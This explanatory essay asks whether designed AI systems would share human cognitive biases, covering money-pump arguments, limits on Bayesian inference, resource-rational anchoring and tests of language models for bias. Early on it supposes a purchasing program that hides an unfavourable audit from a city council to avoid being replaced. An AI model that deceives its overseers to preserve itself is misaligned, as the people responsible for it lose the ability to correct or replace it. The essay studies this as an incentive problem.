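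In a comment on *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, a reader named Phil Goetz questioned the evolutionary explanation for corruption. He asked Yudkowsky to define "corrupt" and to think hard about whether people in power really are more corrupt than everybody else. If they are, the cause might be human evolution, or it might be general facts about competition that would apply equally to competing AIs. Goetz accepted that a single Sysop might not face those pressures, but said Yudkowsky should then state that his claim holds only for a solitary AI in complete control of the world.

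A commenter called Kaj replied that animals needed built-in tendencies because they were not clever enough to work out what would serve them. An AI could be ruthless when it was useful and stop afterwards, so competition would seldom make ruthlessness part of its character. Goetz then rephrased his question, asking whether AIs would face situations in which corruption was their best strategy according to game theory, the study of how best to act given what others might do. If so, he thought it made no difference whether the behaviour had evolved or the AI had "reasoned it out in a millisecond". Kaj agreed that this was possible and said he had been objecting only to the idea that AIs would evolve personality traits as people did.

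Suppose a program handles purchasing for a city and has the goal of keeping costs down over ten years. It calculates that an unfavourable audit would lead the council to replace it with a worse program, and that hiding the audit would save the city £5 million. It could hide the audit for that reason alone, without an inherited love of power. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares studied a related incentive for AIs with all sorts of goals to gather resources and computing power. They thought the existing arguments for this incentive were compelling but "primarily philosophical", and built a mathematical model of it.

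Goetz's objection counts against the claim that power would not corrupt an AI, but it does less to weaken the claim that an AI would lack human biases. Yudkowsky's human usurper is wrong about the benefit to the tribe and probably about his own motives too. The purchasing program may have made no mistake by the standard of its goal. The council is still deceived, but giving the program more accurate beliefs would not prevent that, because its beliefs were already accurate. Somebody would have to change its goal or ensure that hiding the audit did not serve it.

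People can become corrupt without any bias or scheme, simply by carrying on as before when they gain power. Stuart Armstrong, in another comment, observed that doing favours for friends makes a builder a good friend but a politician corrupt. A machine could become corrupt in the same way if it was given power over others and kept habits that were harmless in an assistant.

One commenter came closer to predicting a human-like bias. She thought a Friendly AI would at least need to preserve itself to help people, and might then overestimate its own value compared with theirs. It would then flatter itself as humans do, but without a tribal past to explain it. However, she gave no reason why the AI would overestimate its value more often than underestimate it, so her argument shows only that it could make a mistake, not that it would be biased.

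### Whether it would repair itself

A commenter on the same essay argued that people need mental tricks to compensate for known errors in their reasoning, but an AI "can just correct those errors". Somebody replied that this is true only of an AI that can modify itself, and not every AI can.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One of these is self-improvement. A chess program that makes its own algorithms more efficient will play better from then on, and the same reasoning applies to nearly any goal. Omohundro also expected such systems to make themselves behave approximately like the rational agents of economic theory, because irrational agents waste resources.

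Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, called an agent exploited if it loses resources and gets nothing in return that it values. The simplest way to be exploitable is to have preferences that run in a circle. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay 1 dollar to exchange what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader makes three offers:

1. The agent gives up A and 1 dollar, and gets B.
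2. It gives up B and 1 dollar, and gets C.
3. It gives up C and 1 dollar, and gets A.

The agent accepts each offer because it prefers what it will get. It ends up with A, which it had at the start, and is 3 dollars poorer. The trader can repeat the offers, and an agent that started with 300 dollars will be broke after 100 rounds. Economists call this a money pump. If the agent preferred C to A instead, it would take the first two offers and refuse the third, having spent 2 dollars to get something it wanted more.

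Circular preferences can waste an agent's resources even without a trader to exploit them. In Omohundro's example, somebody who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis drives round in circles, wasting time and fuel.

Bets can be used to exploit inconsistent probabilities in the same way. Suppose an agent gives Linda a 50 per cent chance of being a feminist bank teller but only a 30 per cent chance of being a bank teller. It will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth 1 dollar if she is a feminist bank teller, and it will sell for 30 cents a ticket worth 1 dollar if she is a bank teller. After both trades it is down 20 cents. If she is a feminist bank teller, it wins a dollar on one ticket and pays a dollar on the other. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, it pays out a dollar and wins nothing. If she is not a bank teller, neither ticket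 pays. The agent loses at least 20 cents in every case, so anyone who makes the conjunction error and bets accordingly can be exploited.

Omohundro thought a machine would remove such faults more thoroughly than evolution or the market has, because competition creates pressure to fix only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting. An AI examining its own design could look for every possible weakness and would have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

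That condition still allows a good deal of irrationality. An error would be worth keeping if fixing it took more resources than the error wasted. Repairs are also risky, and Omohundro himself warned that a change to the program might subtly alter the machine's goals and so misdirect everything it did afterwards. A careful machine might therefore leave a small bias alone.

*AI prediction case study 5*, an essay on the website LessWrong, finds strong evidence in Omohundro's paper that an AI could develop these drives, but says that more assumptions are needed to show that it very likely would. The essay gives people as possible counterexamples, because they have goals and many know about their biases, yet few have got rid of them. One answer is that people cannot inspect and change their own minds directly. Omohundro (2008) noted that we don't yet understand our mental "machine code" and can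 do little to alter our hardware. But this answer applies only to machines that understand their own code, and a machine made of software may not.

### Bales's objections

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales examined the exploitation argument in detail and rejected it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, was concerned with AIs at least roughly as capable as people across a wide range of mental work. According to the argument, such systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by probability:

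EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s, a)

Here Cr(s) is the agent's confidence that the world is in state s, and U(s, a) is the utility of doing a in that state. If money were all that mattered, a coin toss that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails would be worth 0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £4 = £3.

Mathematicians have proved that an agent will act as if it maximised expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions:

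- **Completeness:** it can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will swap B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, provided the rest of the gamble is the same.

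The argument needs a money pump for every condition, and Bales found that nobody had produced one for continuity. An agent can break that condition by refusing to run any risk of C, however small. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of C, and the same to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk. This may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the penny removes a risk. Bales thought defenders could avoid this problem, for instance by adding continuity as a simplifying assumption.

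Bales objected more fundamentally to the claim that a capable AI will not be exploitable. He was unsure that AIs would modify themselves, so he considered a broader version of the claim, in which developers work to make AIs competent, the market favours competent AIs, and developers may use AI to build better AI. He agreed that these pressures would probably make AIs less exploitable, but he doubted that they would make AIs immune to exploitation.

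Immunity to money pumps, in which someone exploits an agent's circular preferences through repeated trades, may not be worth much. A circular preference about some rare mineral does no harm until somebody learns of it, wants to exploit it and has the mineral to trade. An agent with perfectly ordered preferences can also still lose its money to a liar, or to an investor who understands the stock market better.

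Immunity also has drawbacks. Effort spent making preferences consistent could go into something else, such as a better understanding of finance, and checking every choice for consistency takes computation. The agent in the money pump illustrates a less obvious drawback that Bales raises. To break the circle, it might design a successor that prefers C to A. But the present agent prefers A to C, so it would expect its successor to pay money to make things worse. The same applies if it edits itself. An agent with circular preferences can therefore have its own reasons to keep them.

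Bales also points to successful institutions that have never eliminated inconsistent preferences. Suppose three company directors rank three plans. Alice's order is Z, X, Y, Bob's is X, Y, Z, and Carol's is Y, Z, X. Each director's ranking is consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies under heavy commercial pressure still decide by majority vote, presumably because the inconsistency seldom harms them much or because voting has other advantages.

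Greater intelligence might make consistency harder. Many animals come closer to satisfying the conditions than people do, and Bales suggests that a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. He doesn't treat this point or the example of the boards as decisive.

Bales concludes that the costs of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits, and that we should expect pressure towards consistency mainly in situations that an AI faces often or where exploitation is a serious danger. That seems right, but he doesn't measure the costs and benefits, and he leaves open whether AIs are easier to exploit than people. An adversary with a copy of an AI could try millions of offers on it in private until one worked, which nobody can do to a human official. An AI exposed to this kind of search would gain more from consistency than Bales's human examples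 suggest.

Bales's last objection is that maximising expected utility rules out no behaviour unless we know what the agent wants. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. It may have wanted a banana at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case each trade was worth the penny, even though the sequence looks like a money pump. We cannot call the agent's choices inconsistent until we know how it sees the options, so we need independent knowledge of an AI's goals to predict its behaviour or judge that it has made an error.

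### Consistent and still wrong

Even if self-repair of this kind fully succeeded, many biases would remain, because the exploitation argument concerns whether an agent's preferences and beliefs are consistent, and false beliefs can be consistent with each other.

A program at an insurance company might estimate that 20 per cent of claims from new customers are fraudulent, when the true figure is 2 per cent. If every claim is for £10,000, and an investigation costs £1,000 and always detects fraud, the program will calculate that an investigation saves £2,000 on average before its cost, and so investigate every claim. The real average saving is £200, so the company loses £800 a claim. The program's estimates are consistent, because it puts the chance that a claim is honest at 80 per cent. Nobody can build a money pump from the error either, because any investigation might uncover a fraud.

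Omohundro's ideal agent has some protection against such an error because it also updates its beliefs on evidence according to the laws of probability. After 200 investigations had turned up about four frauds, the program would have good reason to lower its estimate of the fraud rate. But if it refused new customers' claims instead of investigating them, it would get no evidence of how many were honest.

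Consistent beliefs do not rule out anchoring. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, subjects gave higher estimates of the percentage of African countries in the United Nations after a wheel of fortune landed on a higher number. An agent that thought the wheel carried real information about that percentage would do the same, and its beliefs would be consistent before and after the spin. Checking them for consistency would not reveal its mistake about the wheel.

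Self-repair is even harder for the overconfident candidate for chief. His preferences can be perfectly consistent, and if he could inspect his own mind, he would be just as overconfident in judging what he found. He also has little to gain from correcting the error, since it got him the job. A mind that repairs itself to avoid harm will remove the errors that harm it, but most of the harm from a chief who overrates himself falls on the tribe.

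## Why limited computation causes errors in any reasoner

A designed mind would still have to reason with limited computation, even though it would not inherit instincts from human ancestors. Yudkowsky blamed many human heuristics on slow neurons, and processors are far faster. But the work required for some kinds of exact reasoning grows much faster than any processor's speed.

### How the work grows

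Suppose an insurance office records n yes-or-no facts about every claim, such as whether the claimant has a receipt. A full joint distribution is a table that lists the probability of every combination of these facts. Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations, so n facts need 2ⁿ entries. Ten facts need 1,024 entries and thirty need about a billion. Three hundred need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store the table.

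A Bayesian network avoids the table by recording only which facts directly affect which others. In an example from Pearl and Russell's *Bayesian Networks*, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain or the sprinkler makes the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. If the season is either wet or dry, the full table for these five facts has 32 entries. The network needs 11 probabilities: one for the season, two each for the rain and the sprinkler, four for the wetness and two for the slipperiness. A network of 300 facts, each with at most three direct causes, needs no more than 2,400 probabilities.

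The network makes the probabilities easy to store, but answering questions with them can still be very hard. Working out how likely it is that the sprinkler was on, given that the pavement is slippery, means adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of season, rain and wetness that fit. In a large network, the number of combinations can again double with every extra fact.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in general Bayesian networks, which means calculating the probability of some facts given others, is NP-hard. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions anyone can check quickly. For example, finding a staff timetable that satisfies 500 rules may take a very long time, but a clerk can check a finished one in an afternoon. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for solving every problem in NP. A method counts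 as fast if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the proof works because a Bayesian network can represent a problem like the timetable. The network decides each of n yes-or-no choices by a fair coin toss and includes a statement that is true exactly when the choices satisfy every rule. If k of the 2ⁿ combinations satisfy the rules, this statement has probability k/2ⁿ. Anyone who can calculate that probability can therefore tell whether k is zero, and so whether the timetable is possible.

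Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that finding an approximate answer is NP-hard too. In the coin-toss example, an answer that is right to within a factor of two must be zero when k is zero and more than zero otherwise, so it still reveals whether the timetable is possible. Dagum and Luby also proved the result for answers that only have to be within a fixed distance of the truth. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij criticise psychologists for assuming that a mind could escape the problem by approximating, and point out that even finding an explanation with at least a given probability, instead of the most probable one, is NP-hard.

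These results apply to methods that must handle every possible network, and many networks are easy. If each of 300 facts depends only on the one before it, a program can work along the chain and get an exact answer almost at once. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) describes the general condition, roughly that the links form something close to a tree and each variable has few possible values. Dagum and Luby later found a fast approximate method for networks without extreme probabilities. Huggins concludes that the hard cases arise when facts come close to determining one another. This is a problem for an administrator, because strict rules ("no claim is payable without a receipt") make some facts determine others.

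A reasoner also cannot always tell beforehand whether a problem is easy. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) presents a method that is guaranteed to be fast on certain well-defined classes of problem, but notes that a user does not know in advance how demanding a version of the method a given problem will need. A machine with wide responsibilities would therefore sometimes have to approximate.

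### The Novamente formula

Approximation causes errors, but those errors are not necessarily biases. A program can estimate a probability by simulating a network many times and counting the results. The estimate gradually improves with more samples, and if the program samples fairly, its errors are mostly noise. Bias appears when a shortcut relies on an assumption that is wrong more often in one direction than the other.

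Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, described a case of this in Novamente, an AI system he and his colleagues were building. *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006) announced a draft chapter on cognitive biases to SL4 and several other mailing lists, and Goertzel replied that the chapter reminded him of heuristics and biases in Novamente.

The system had to estimate how likely something was to belong to two categories at once. Its first version multiplied the two probabilities, which is correct if the categories are independent, meaning that belonging to one makes no difference to the chance of belonging to the other. This worked on randomly generated sets. But the categories that Novamente actually used tended to be cohesive, with members that resembled one another, and the developers found that multiplying systematically underestimated how much they overlapped. They replaced it with

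P(A and B) ≈ P(A)P(B) / min(1, P(A) + P(B))

The formula represents each category as an arc on a circle of circumference 1. If two arcs of lengths a and b are placed at random, their average overlap is ab, counting no overlap as zero. If a + b is at most 1, the arcs overlap with probability a + b, so their average overlap when they do is ab/(a + b). If a + b is more than 1, they always overlap and the average is just ab.

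Goertzel supposed that 1 per cent of people were bank tellers and 10 per cent were active feminists. Multiplying these proportions gives 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 for feminist bank tellers, while the new formula gives 0.001/0.11, or about 0.009.

The new formula never rates a conjunction as more probable than either of its parts, which is the error people make about Linda. When P(A) + P(B) is below 1, the formula multiplies P(A) by P(B)/(P(A) + P(B)). This fraction is at most 1, so the result cannot exceed P(A), and by the same reasoning it cannot exceed P(B). When the sum is 1 or more, the formula is plain multiplication, which cannot exceed either probability. Goertzel also applied it to the Linda problem, assuming that half the people who fit her description are feminists and one in a thousand is a bank teller. It gave 0.000998 for "feminist bank teller" and 0.001 for "bank teller", which is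 the right order by a small margin.

He called the formula a crude heuristic that might lead to errors, but thought that its probabilistic framework prevented the gross errors of human common sense. The formula can also produce gross errors, however. Suppose that 1 per cent of a town's taxpayers are dentists and 10 per cent of taxpayers evade tax. The formula estimates that dentists who evade tax make up about 0.91 per cent of all taxpayers, which is 91 per cent of dentists. If dentists are no more dishonest than anybody else, the right figure is 10 per cent. Applied to the 90 per cent of taxpayers who are honest, the formula estimates that 99 per cent of dentists are honest. The two estimates add up to 190 per cent of dentists, although neither violates the conjunction rule.

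Goertzel meant the formula for cohesive categories, and tax evaders and honest taxpayers may not be cohesive. Even for cohesive categories, the formula can be wrong because it uses only their sizes. For two categories of 0.3 each, it gives an overlap of 0.09/0.6 = 0.15. That is fifteen times too high if the true overlap is 0.01, and half the true overlap of 0.3 if the categories have exactly the same members. Such errors would cancel out on average if real categories were scattered like arcs on a circle. But a program that dealt mostly with near-synonyms, such as "lawyer" and "attorney", would underestimate almost every overlap.

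Goertzel's numbers illustrate how a program can avoid a famous human bias by using a shortcut that has its own biases. They don't measure how often Novamente went wrong in practice.

### Making the best of limited computation

Herbert Simon, an American economist and a founder of AI research, argued in the 1950s that a rational way of deciding has to suit the limits of the mind that uses it. He called one such method satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. This view became known as bounded rationality. Simon avoided defining it precisely, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths says in *Humans* that he did so on purpose, to make people think about alternatives.

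AI researchers later supplied a precise version. As Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, explain, a program is bounded-optimal for a particular machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. They apply this standard to people. A reasoner is resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time and computation, even where some answers come out wrong. It therefore uses whichever method m gives the highest value of

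(expected benefit of acting on m's answers) − (cost of m's computation)

Griffiths thinks this is a fairer standard for people and machines alike, because neither can always find the act with the highest expected utility.

*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder et al., 2017) uses this idea to explain anchoring. On this account, people start from a number they have in mind and adjust it in steps to fit what they know. Each step takes time, and later steps improve the estimate less than earlier ones. A sensible reasoner stops when another step isn't worth the time, which leaves the estimate a little too close to the starting number.

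A simplified example shows that this does not depend on being human. A program at the insurance office values each claim by starting from the value of the previous one. The evidence on the next claim supports £6,000. Each step of checking costs £30 and halves the distance between the program's estimate and that figure. Every pound of remaining error costs the office 10p. If the previous claim was for £10,000, the program starts £4,000 too high, and its first three steps save £200, £100 and £50. A fourth would save only £25, so if the office has set the number of steps sensibly, the program stops at £6,500. If the previous claim was for £2,000, it stops at £5,500. The £1,000 difference is anchoring, and reducing it further would cost the office more than it saved.

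The psychologists' model is more complicated because its steps are partly random. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) found that such a reasoner can make reasonably accurate decisions long before its estimates stop depending on the starting value.

If the account is right, people should adjust less from a starting number when the penalty for taking time is high, and more when the penalty for errors is high. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed both predictions in two experiments, whether people came up with the starting number themselves or were given it. In earlier studies, which also fit the account, people adjusted less under time pressure, after drinking alcohol or when they had something else to think about. Offering money for accuracy usually helped when people had come up with their own starting number (for instance, the boiling point of water at sea level, for a question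 about its boiling point on Mount Everest), but often failed when the experimenter had supplied one. Joseph Simmons and colleagues suggested in 2010 that money helps only when people know in which direction to adjust.

These results support the claim that people stop adjusting for good reasons, but they don't explain why anyone would start from a number on a wheel of fortune. Lieder and colleagues reply that a number in a question is usually a hint in ordinary conversation, so starting from it is a sensible habit. That is plausible, but Tversky and Kahneman's subjects had watched the wheel spin. Lieder (2020) goes further, arguing that anchoring reflects a rational use of limited resources and so does not show that people are fundamentally irrational. This may be true of the habit in general, even though it serves people badly when the number is random.

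*Heuristics & Biases*, a wiki entry by brook, reserves the term "cognitive bias" for obstacles to truth that come from the shape of our mental machinery, and excludes those that come from limited computing power. On that definition, the insurance program's error is not a cognitive bias, though the distinction may not matter to a customer who gets £500 too little because the previous claim was small.

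Griffiths explains people's exaggerated fear of sharks and plane crashes in a similar way. Suppose somebody decides whether to play Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, by imagining a few rounds. If he imagines ten rounds at the true odds, there is a 16 per cent chance that none is fatal, and he may conclude that the game is safe. Griffiths says the most reliable way to decide from a few samples is to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how much it matters. For an act with a 99 per cent chance of costing £1 and a 1 per cent chance of costing £500, these weights are 0.99 and 5, so the disaster makes up 83 per cent of what the decider imagines. Anyone who judges how likely the disaster is by how often it comes to mind will greatly overestimate it. A program that kept a record of the true odds could correct for this, so it might be able to sample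 this way without the bias.

Griffiths also explains optimism without appealing to tribal politics. Suppose someone can plan only five years of a twenty-year career. A planner who judges the odds accurately would pass up an unlikely opportunity whose main reward comes after the fifth year, because the plan doesn't include that reward. A planner who overestimates the chance of success will try more of these opportunities and fail at most of them, but may do better over the whole career. The same could hold for a machine that can't plan far enough ahead. This weakens the argument that only human evolution would produce human errors, though a machine could also avoid the problem by estimating the later rewards directly.

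### Biases peculiar to machines

If biases come from making the best use of limited resources, a reasoner with different resources should have different biases. Lieder and Griffiths say that large enough changes in a mind's limits may require redoing the analysis. They mean changes such as exhaustion, but the point applies more strongly to a change from a brain to a computer.

Suppose a person and a program both assess applications. The person finds it tiring to remember details, so she relies on a general impression of each applicant. The program can recall every word with very little computation, but it has to wait a day whenever it asks an applicant for missing information. It might therefore learn to fill the gaps with typical values. It would then undervalue unusually good applicants who left a box empty, and overvalue unusually bad ones. Under this theory, machines and people can still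 share some biases. The insurance program, like people, anchors because each step uses limited resources.

In *Biased AI heuistics*, a post on LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong worried about such errors in an extremely capable AI that relied on huge numbers of heuristics. People understand human biases and ideal reasoners fairly well, so they have some chance of predicting a human or an ideal reasoner. A machine with unfamiliar biases would be harder to predict. Armstrong's example was an AI that changed its views too fast when it received new information. He thought people could probably detect this easily if the AI did it everywhere, but perhaps not if the tendency varied with the subject and the kind of information.

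One commenter suggested that heuristics might make a machine easier to predict, because a heuristic is easier to calculate than the full answer. That is true of a single known rule such as Novamente's, but it helps less if there are thousands of unwritten rules. Another commenter asked why biases mattered, since humans function well enough with them. The reply was that the AI might function very well and still be harder to keep safe, because people would be worse at predicting its decisions.

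An unfamiliar bias is hard to find partly because there are so many possibilities to check. When auditing a human assessor, an auditor can start from the biases that psychologists have already catalogued. But if a program goes wrong only when three particular features out of 50 occur together in a file, there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and the auditor has no reason to begin with the right one.

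Bales raised the difficulty of judging an agent's choices without knowing its goals, and even a complete record of a machine's decisions would not remove it. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if we don't know how rational an agent is, we cannot work out its goals from its behaviour alone. Suppose a bank's program refuses loans to many new customers with good records, either because rewarding loyalty is one of its goals or because it overestimates the risk. The bank can still test the program against the bank's own standard. If the bank cares only about repayment, it can lend to a random sample of the customers the program refused and count how many default. A low default rate would show that the program had made a mistake by that standard, but not whether its beliefs or its goals were the cause.

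Another LessWrong contributor expected early AIs to rely on improvised shortcuts and so have "their own set of cognitive biases". The contributor suggested that an AI might need ten times as much processing power to reason properly about the real world as it would to use shortcuts. The prediction is reasonable, but the figure of ten is a guess, and it implies that the biases would fade once computers were ten times faster.

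### What more computing power would change

More computing power would remove some errors. If a step of checking at the insurance office cost £3 instead of £30, the program would take seven steps instead of three. It would value the £6,000 claim at £6,031 after a large claim and £5,969 after a small one, so the gap due to anchoring would fall from £1,000 to about £62. Sampling errors also shrink, but more slowly, because a program needs a hundred times as many samples to cut its typical error to a tenth. These gains are a good reason to expect a fast machine to anchor less than a person on the same task, if both stop checking for the reason Lieder and colleagues give. Only experiments can show whether language models make fewer such errors when they reason for longer.

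Faster computers hardly help with problems whose work doubles with every extra fact. A computer ten times as fast can handle about three more facts in a full joint distribution, since 2³ is 8, and one a million times as fast can handle about 20 more. An office that could manage 30 facts could then manage 50, still far short of 300. The blog post *some issues with bayesian epistemology* argues that exact probabilistic reasoning about every conceivable problem is physically impossible, and that for many problems the work still grows exponentially even when an answer within a constant factor is good enough.

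When such a problem has a structure that better methods can use, those methods help more than faster machines. An office might also redesign its rules to make its questions easy to answer exactly. But the redesign could introduce its own bias if it simplified the questions by ignoring connections between facts that matter to the people affected.

A faster computer also doesn't correct an error that is built into the shortcut. Novamente's formula returns 0.15 for two categories of 0.3 on any computer. A faster machine could count the members that the categories share instead, but only if it had records of them and somebody had first noticed that the formula was wrong.

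Finally, the people who run a machine may use extra computing power for something other than more checking. If checking became ten times cheaper, the insurance office could give each claim seven steps. But it could instead keep the limit of three and value ten times as many claims for the same money, and every estimate would be as anchored as before.

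## How to test a machine for cognitive bias

On 17 December 2000, Michael Butler asked the Extropians list how people could tell whether a superintelligence was sound if it ran its self-tests and reported that all was well (Butler 2000, *Super, OK; Intelligence, OK; but..., was Re*). He was concerned with a flaw subtler than insanity, which would leave the machine effective but might still cause problems for the whole human race. He also asked what, apart from another superintelligence, could challenge such a machine.

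A self-test is poor evidence because the machine may check its answers with the same faulty reasoning that produced them. But people can check its answers for consistency if they know how the right answers must relate to one another. For example, an auditor who can't value an insurance claim can give the machine the same claim twice, once in a blue folder and once in a red one. If the two valuations are £6,000 and £7,000, at least one is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies this idea to systems whose answers people can hardly verify, such as a program with superhuman skill at judging chess positions.

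### Two versions of one question

Tests for cognitive bias use the same method, but replace the folder with a feature known to mislead people. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for anchoring. The language model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to set a budget for promoting a new service on social media. In the control version, the model simply chooses a level. In the other version, it must first say whether it intends to allocate more than 87 per cent before choosing. Both versions offer 11 options, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

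The tester puts each version to the model in a separate conversation, because a model that saw both could simply make its answers match.

One answer to each version is not enough to measure a small shift. Language models usually pick each word at random, according to calculated probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model picks the most probable word. Malberg and colleagues set the temperature to zero and collected one answer per version, while Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, set it to 1 and collected ten.

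A single answer at temperature zero can exaggerate a shift or hide it. If a model gives option 5 a 51 per cent chance and option 6 a 49 per cent chance, and the manipulation swaps them, its answer jumps by a whole option although its average moves by only 0.02. If the chances go from 90 and 10 per cent to 60 and 40, the average moves by 0.3 and the answer stays the same. Testing many different questions reduces this problem, since the jumps and the hidden shifts partly balance out.

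Some testers avoid sampling. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) recorded the probability that each model gave to every answer from 0 to 100 per cent, then averaged the answers, weighted by those probabilities. This removes sampling noise, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and captures only the answer the model would give before writing out any reasoning.

If a test gives the model fixed options, a program can read thousands of its answers, as long as the model picks one of the options. One model that Kraishan tested gave a raw quantity, such as a percentage, instead of an option number in 7.2 per cent of its responses, and Kraishan excluded those responses. A model that often fails to choose can look unbiased. The smallest model that Malberg and colleagues tested had a surprisingly low bias score, but it failed to pick an option in a third of the tests.

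### Scoring the shift

Kraishan turns the answers into a bias score:

s = k × (mean with manipulation − mean of control) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of points on the scale, so n − 1 is the largest possible shift. The factor k is +1 if the manipulation moves people up the scale and −1 if it moves them down, so a positive score means a shift in the human direction. If the average answer to the budget question is option 4.0 in the control version and 6.5 after the question about 87 per cent, the score is (6.5 − 4.0)/10 = 0.25, which means the irrelevant number moved the answer by a quarter of the scale.

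"Not invented here", people's tendency to rate a proposal lower when it comes from outside their own group, is an example with k = −1. If a model rates a proposal 5.0 on a seven-point scale when it comes from a colleague and 4.4 when it comes from another company, the score is −1 × (4.4 − 5.0)/6 = 0.1.

The score depends partly on the control answer. A model that chooses option 9 out of 11 in the control condition can move up by only two options, so its score cannot exceed 0.2 however strongly the manipulation affects it.

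Scores from different studies may not be comparable either. Malberg and colleagues usually divide the shift between two answers by the larger answer, while Kraishan divides it by the range of the scale. On Malberg and colleagues' seven-point scale, a move from 1 to 2 scores 0.5 and a move from 6 to 7 scores 0.14. With Kraishan's formula, both moves score 0.17.

Anchoring has an older measure of its own, which Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman published in 1995. It compares estimates made after a high anchor with estimates made after a low one:

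anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If the anchors are 20 and 80, and the median estimates are 30 and 54, the index is (54 − 30)/(80 − 20) = 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36. Medians are useful because one extreme estimate hardly changes them.

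Because the index compares two anchored groups, it does not show whether both anchors had an effect. An index of 0.4 could come entirely from the high anchor. Adding a third group that sees no anchor would show the effect of each anchor separately.

### Faults in the questions

A famous test may show only what a model learned in training, as GPT-4's answers about Linda suggested. The remedy is to write new questions. Valencia-Clavijo kept the question about African countries in the United Nations only to check that the method worked, and left it out of the overall results. The other questions were about groups such as Asian or French-speaking countries, and some used new anchors, still 55 points apart.

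For *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) had a language model write questions about little-known facts, such as the number of fjords in Norway. Human reviewers filtered the questions, and the researchers ran tests to make sure the models could not already answer them correctly.

Familiarity with test problems does not explain every human-like answer. A review, *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2024), describes a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved consistently on published problems and new ones about operations management. But once new problems are published, models can be trained on them too. Malberg and colleagues ask people not to train models on their published tests, but they cannot enforce this.

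An anchor may also carry real information, in which case a good reasoner should use it. *Fooling with facts* (2019) reports an online experiment in which people made about 13,000 predictions after seeing numerical hints, usually past values of the outcome. The average anchoring index was 0.61, compared with 0.49 in Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiment. Some of the hints' influence was probably sensible, because past values help predict future ones.

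Lieder and colleagues hold that even a bare comparison, such as "more or fewer than 2,500 fjords", can act as a hint. A tester can avoid this by using a number from an obviously irrelevant source. Huang and colleagues did so in a second set of questions. In one, they told the model that a slot machine had stopped on 114 before asking how many kilograms a pelican weighs. Such numbers affected GPT-4o on 13 per cent of questions, while the comparisons affected it on 37 per cent. The two sets used different questions and measures, so information in the anchors does not account for the whole gap. A model may also associate a slot machine with the wheel of fortune. A more ordinary source, such as the reference number on a file, would avoid that.

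The order of the options can affect a model's answers more than the manipulation does. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three models picked the first option in 77 to 79 per cent of opinion questions, when chance would have given 37 per cent. If both versions of the budget question listed 0 per cent first, a model that always picks the first option would score zero and seem immune to anchoring. If the control version started at 0 and the other version started at 100, the same model would get the highest possible score, even though the anchor had no effect on its answers. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a randomly chosen half of their tests. The tester should also use the same order for both versions in a pair, or convert the answers to a common scale and balance the orders across pairs.

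### Too few questions

Asking the same question more often cannot make up for having too few questions. Say a tester writes five anchoring questions and asks each one thousands of times, which gives almost exact scores of 0.40, 0.30, 0.10, 0.00 and −0.05. The average is 0.15, but the scores differ so much that the average for all questions of this kind could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.09 and 0.39 (a 95 per cent confidence interval). Asking each question another thousand times would not narrow this range. Fifty questions with the same average and spread would narrow it to about 0.10 to 0.20.

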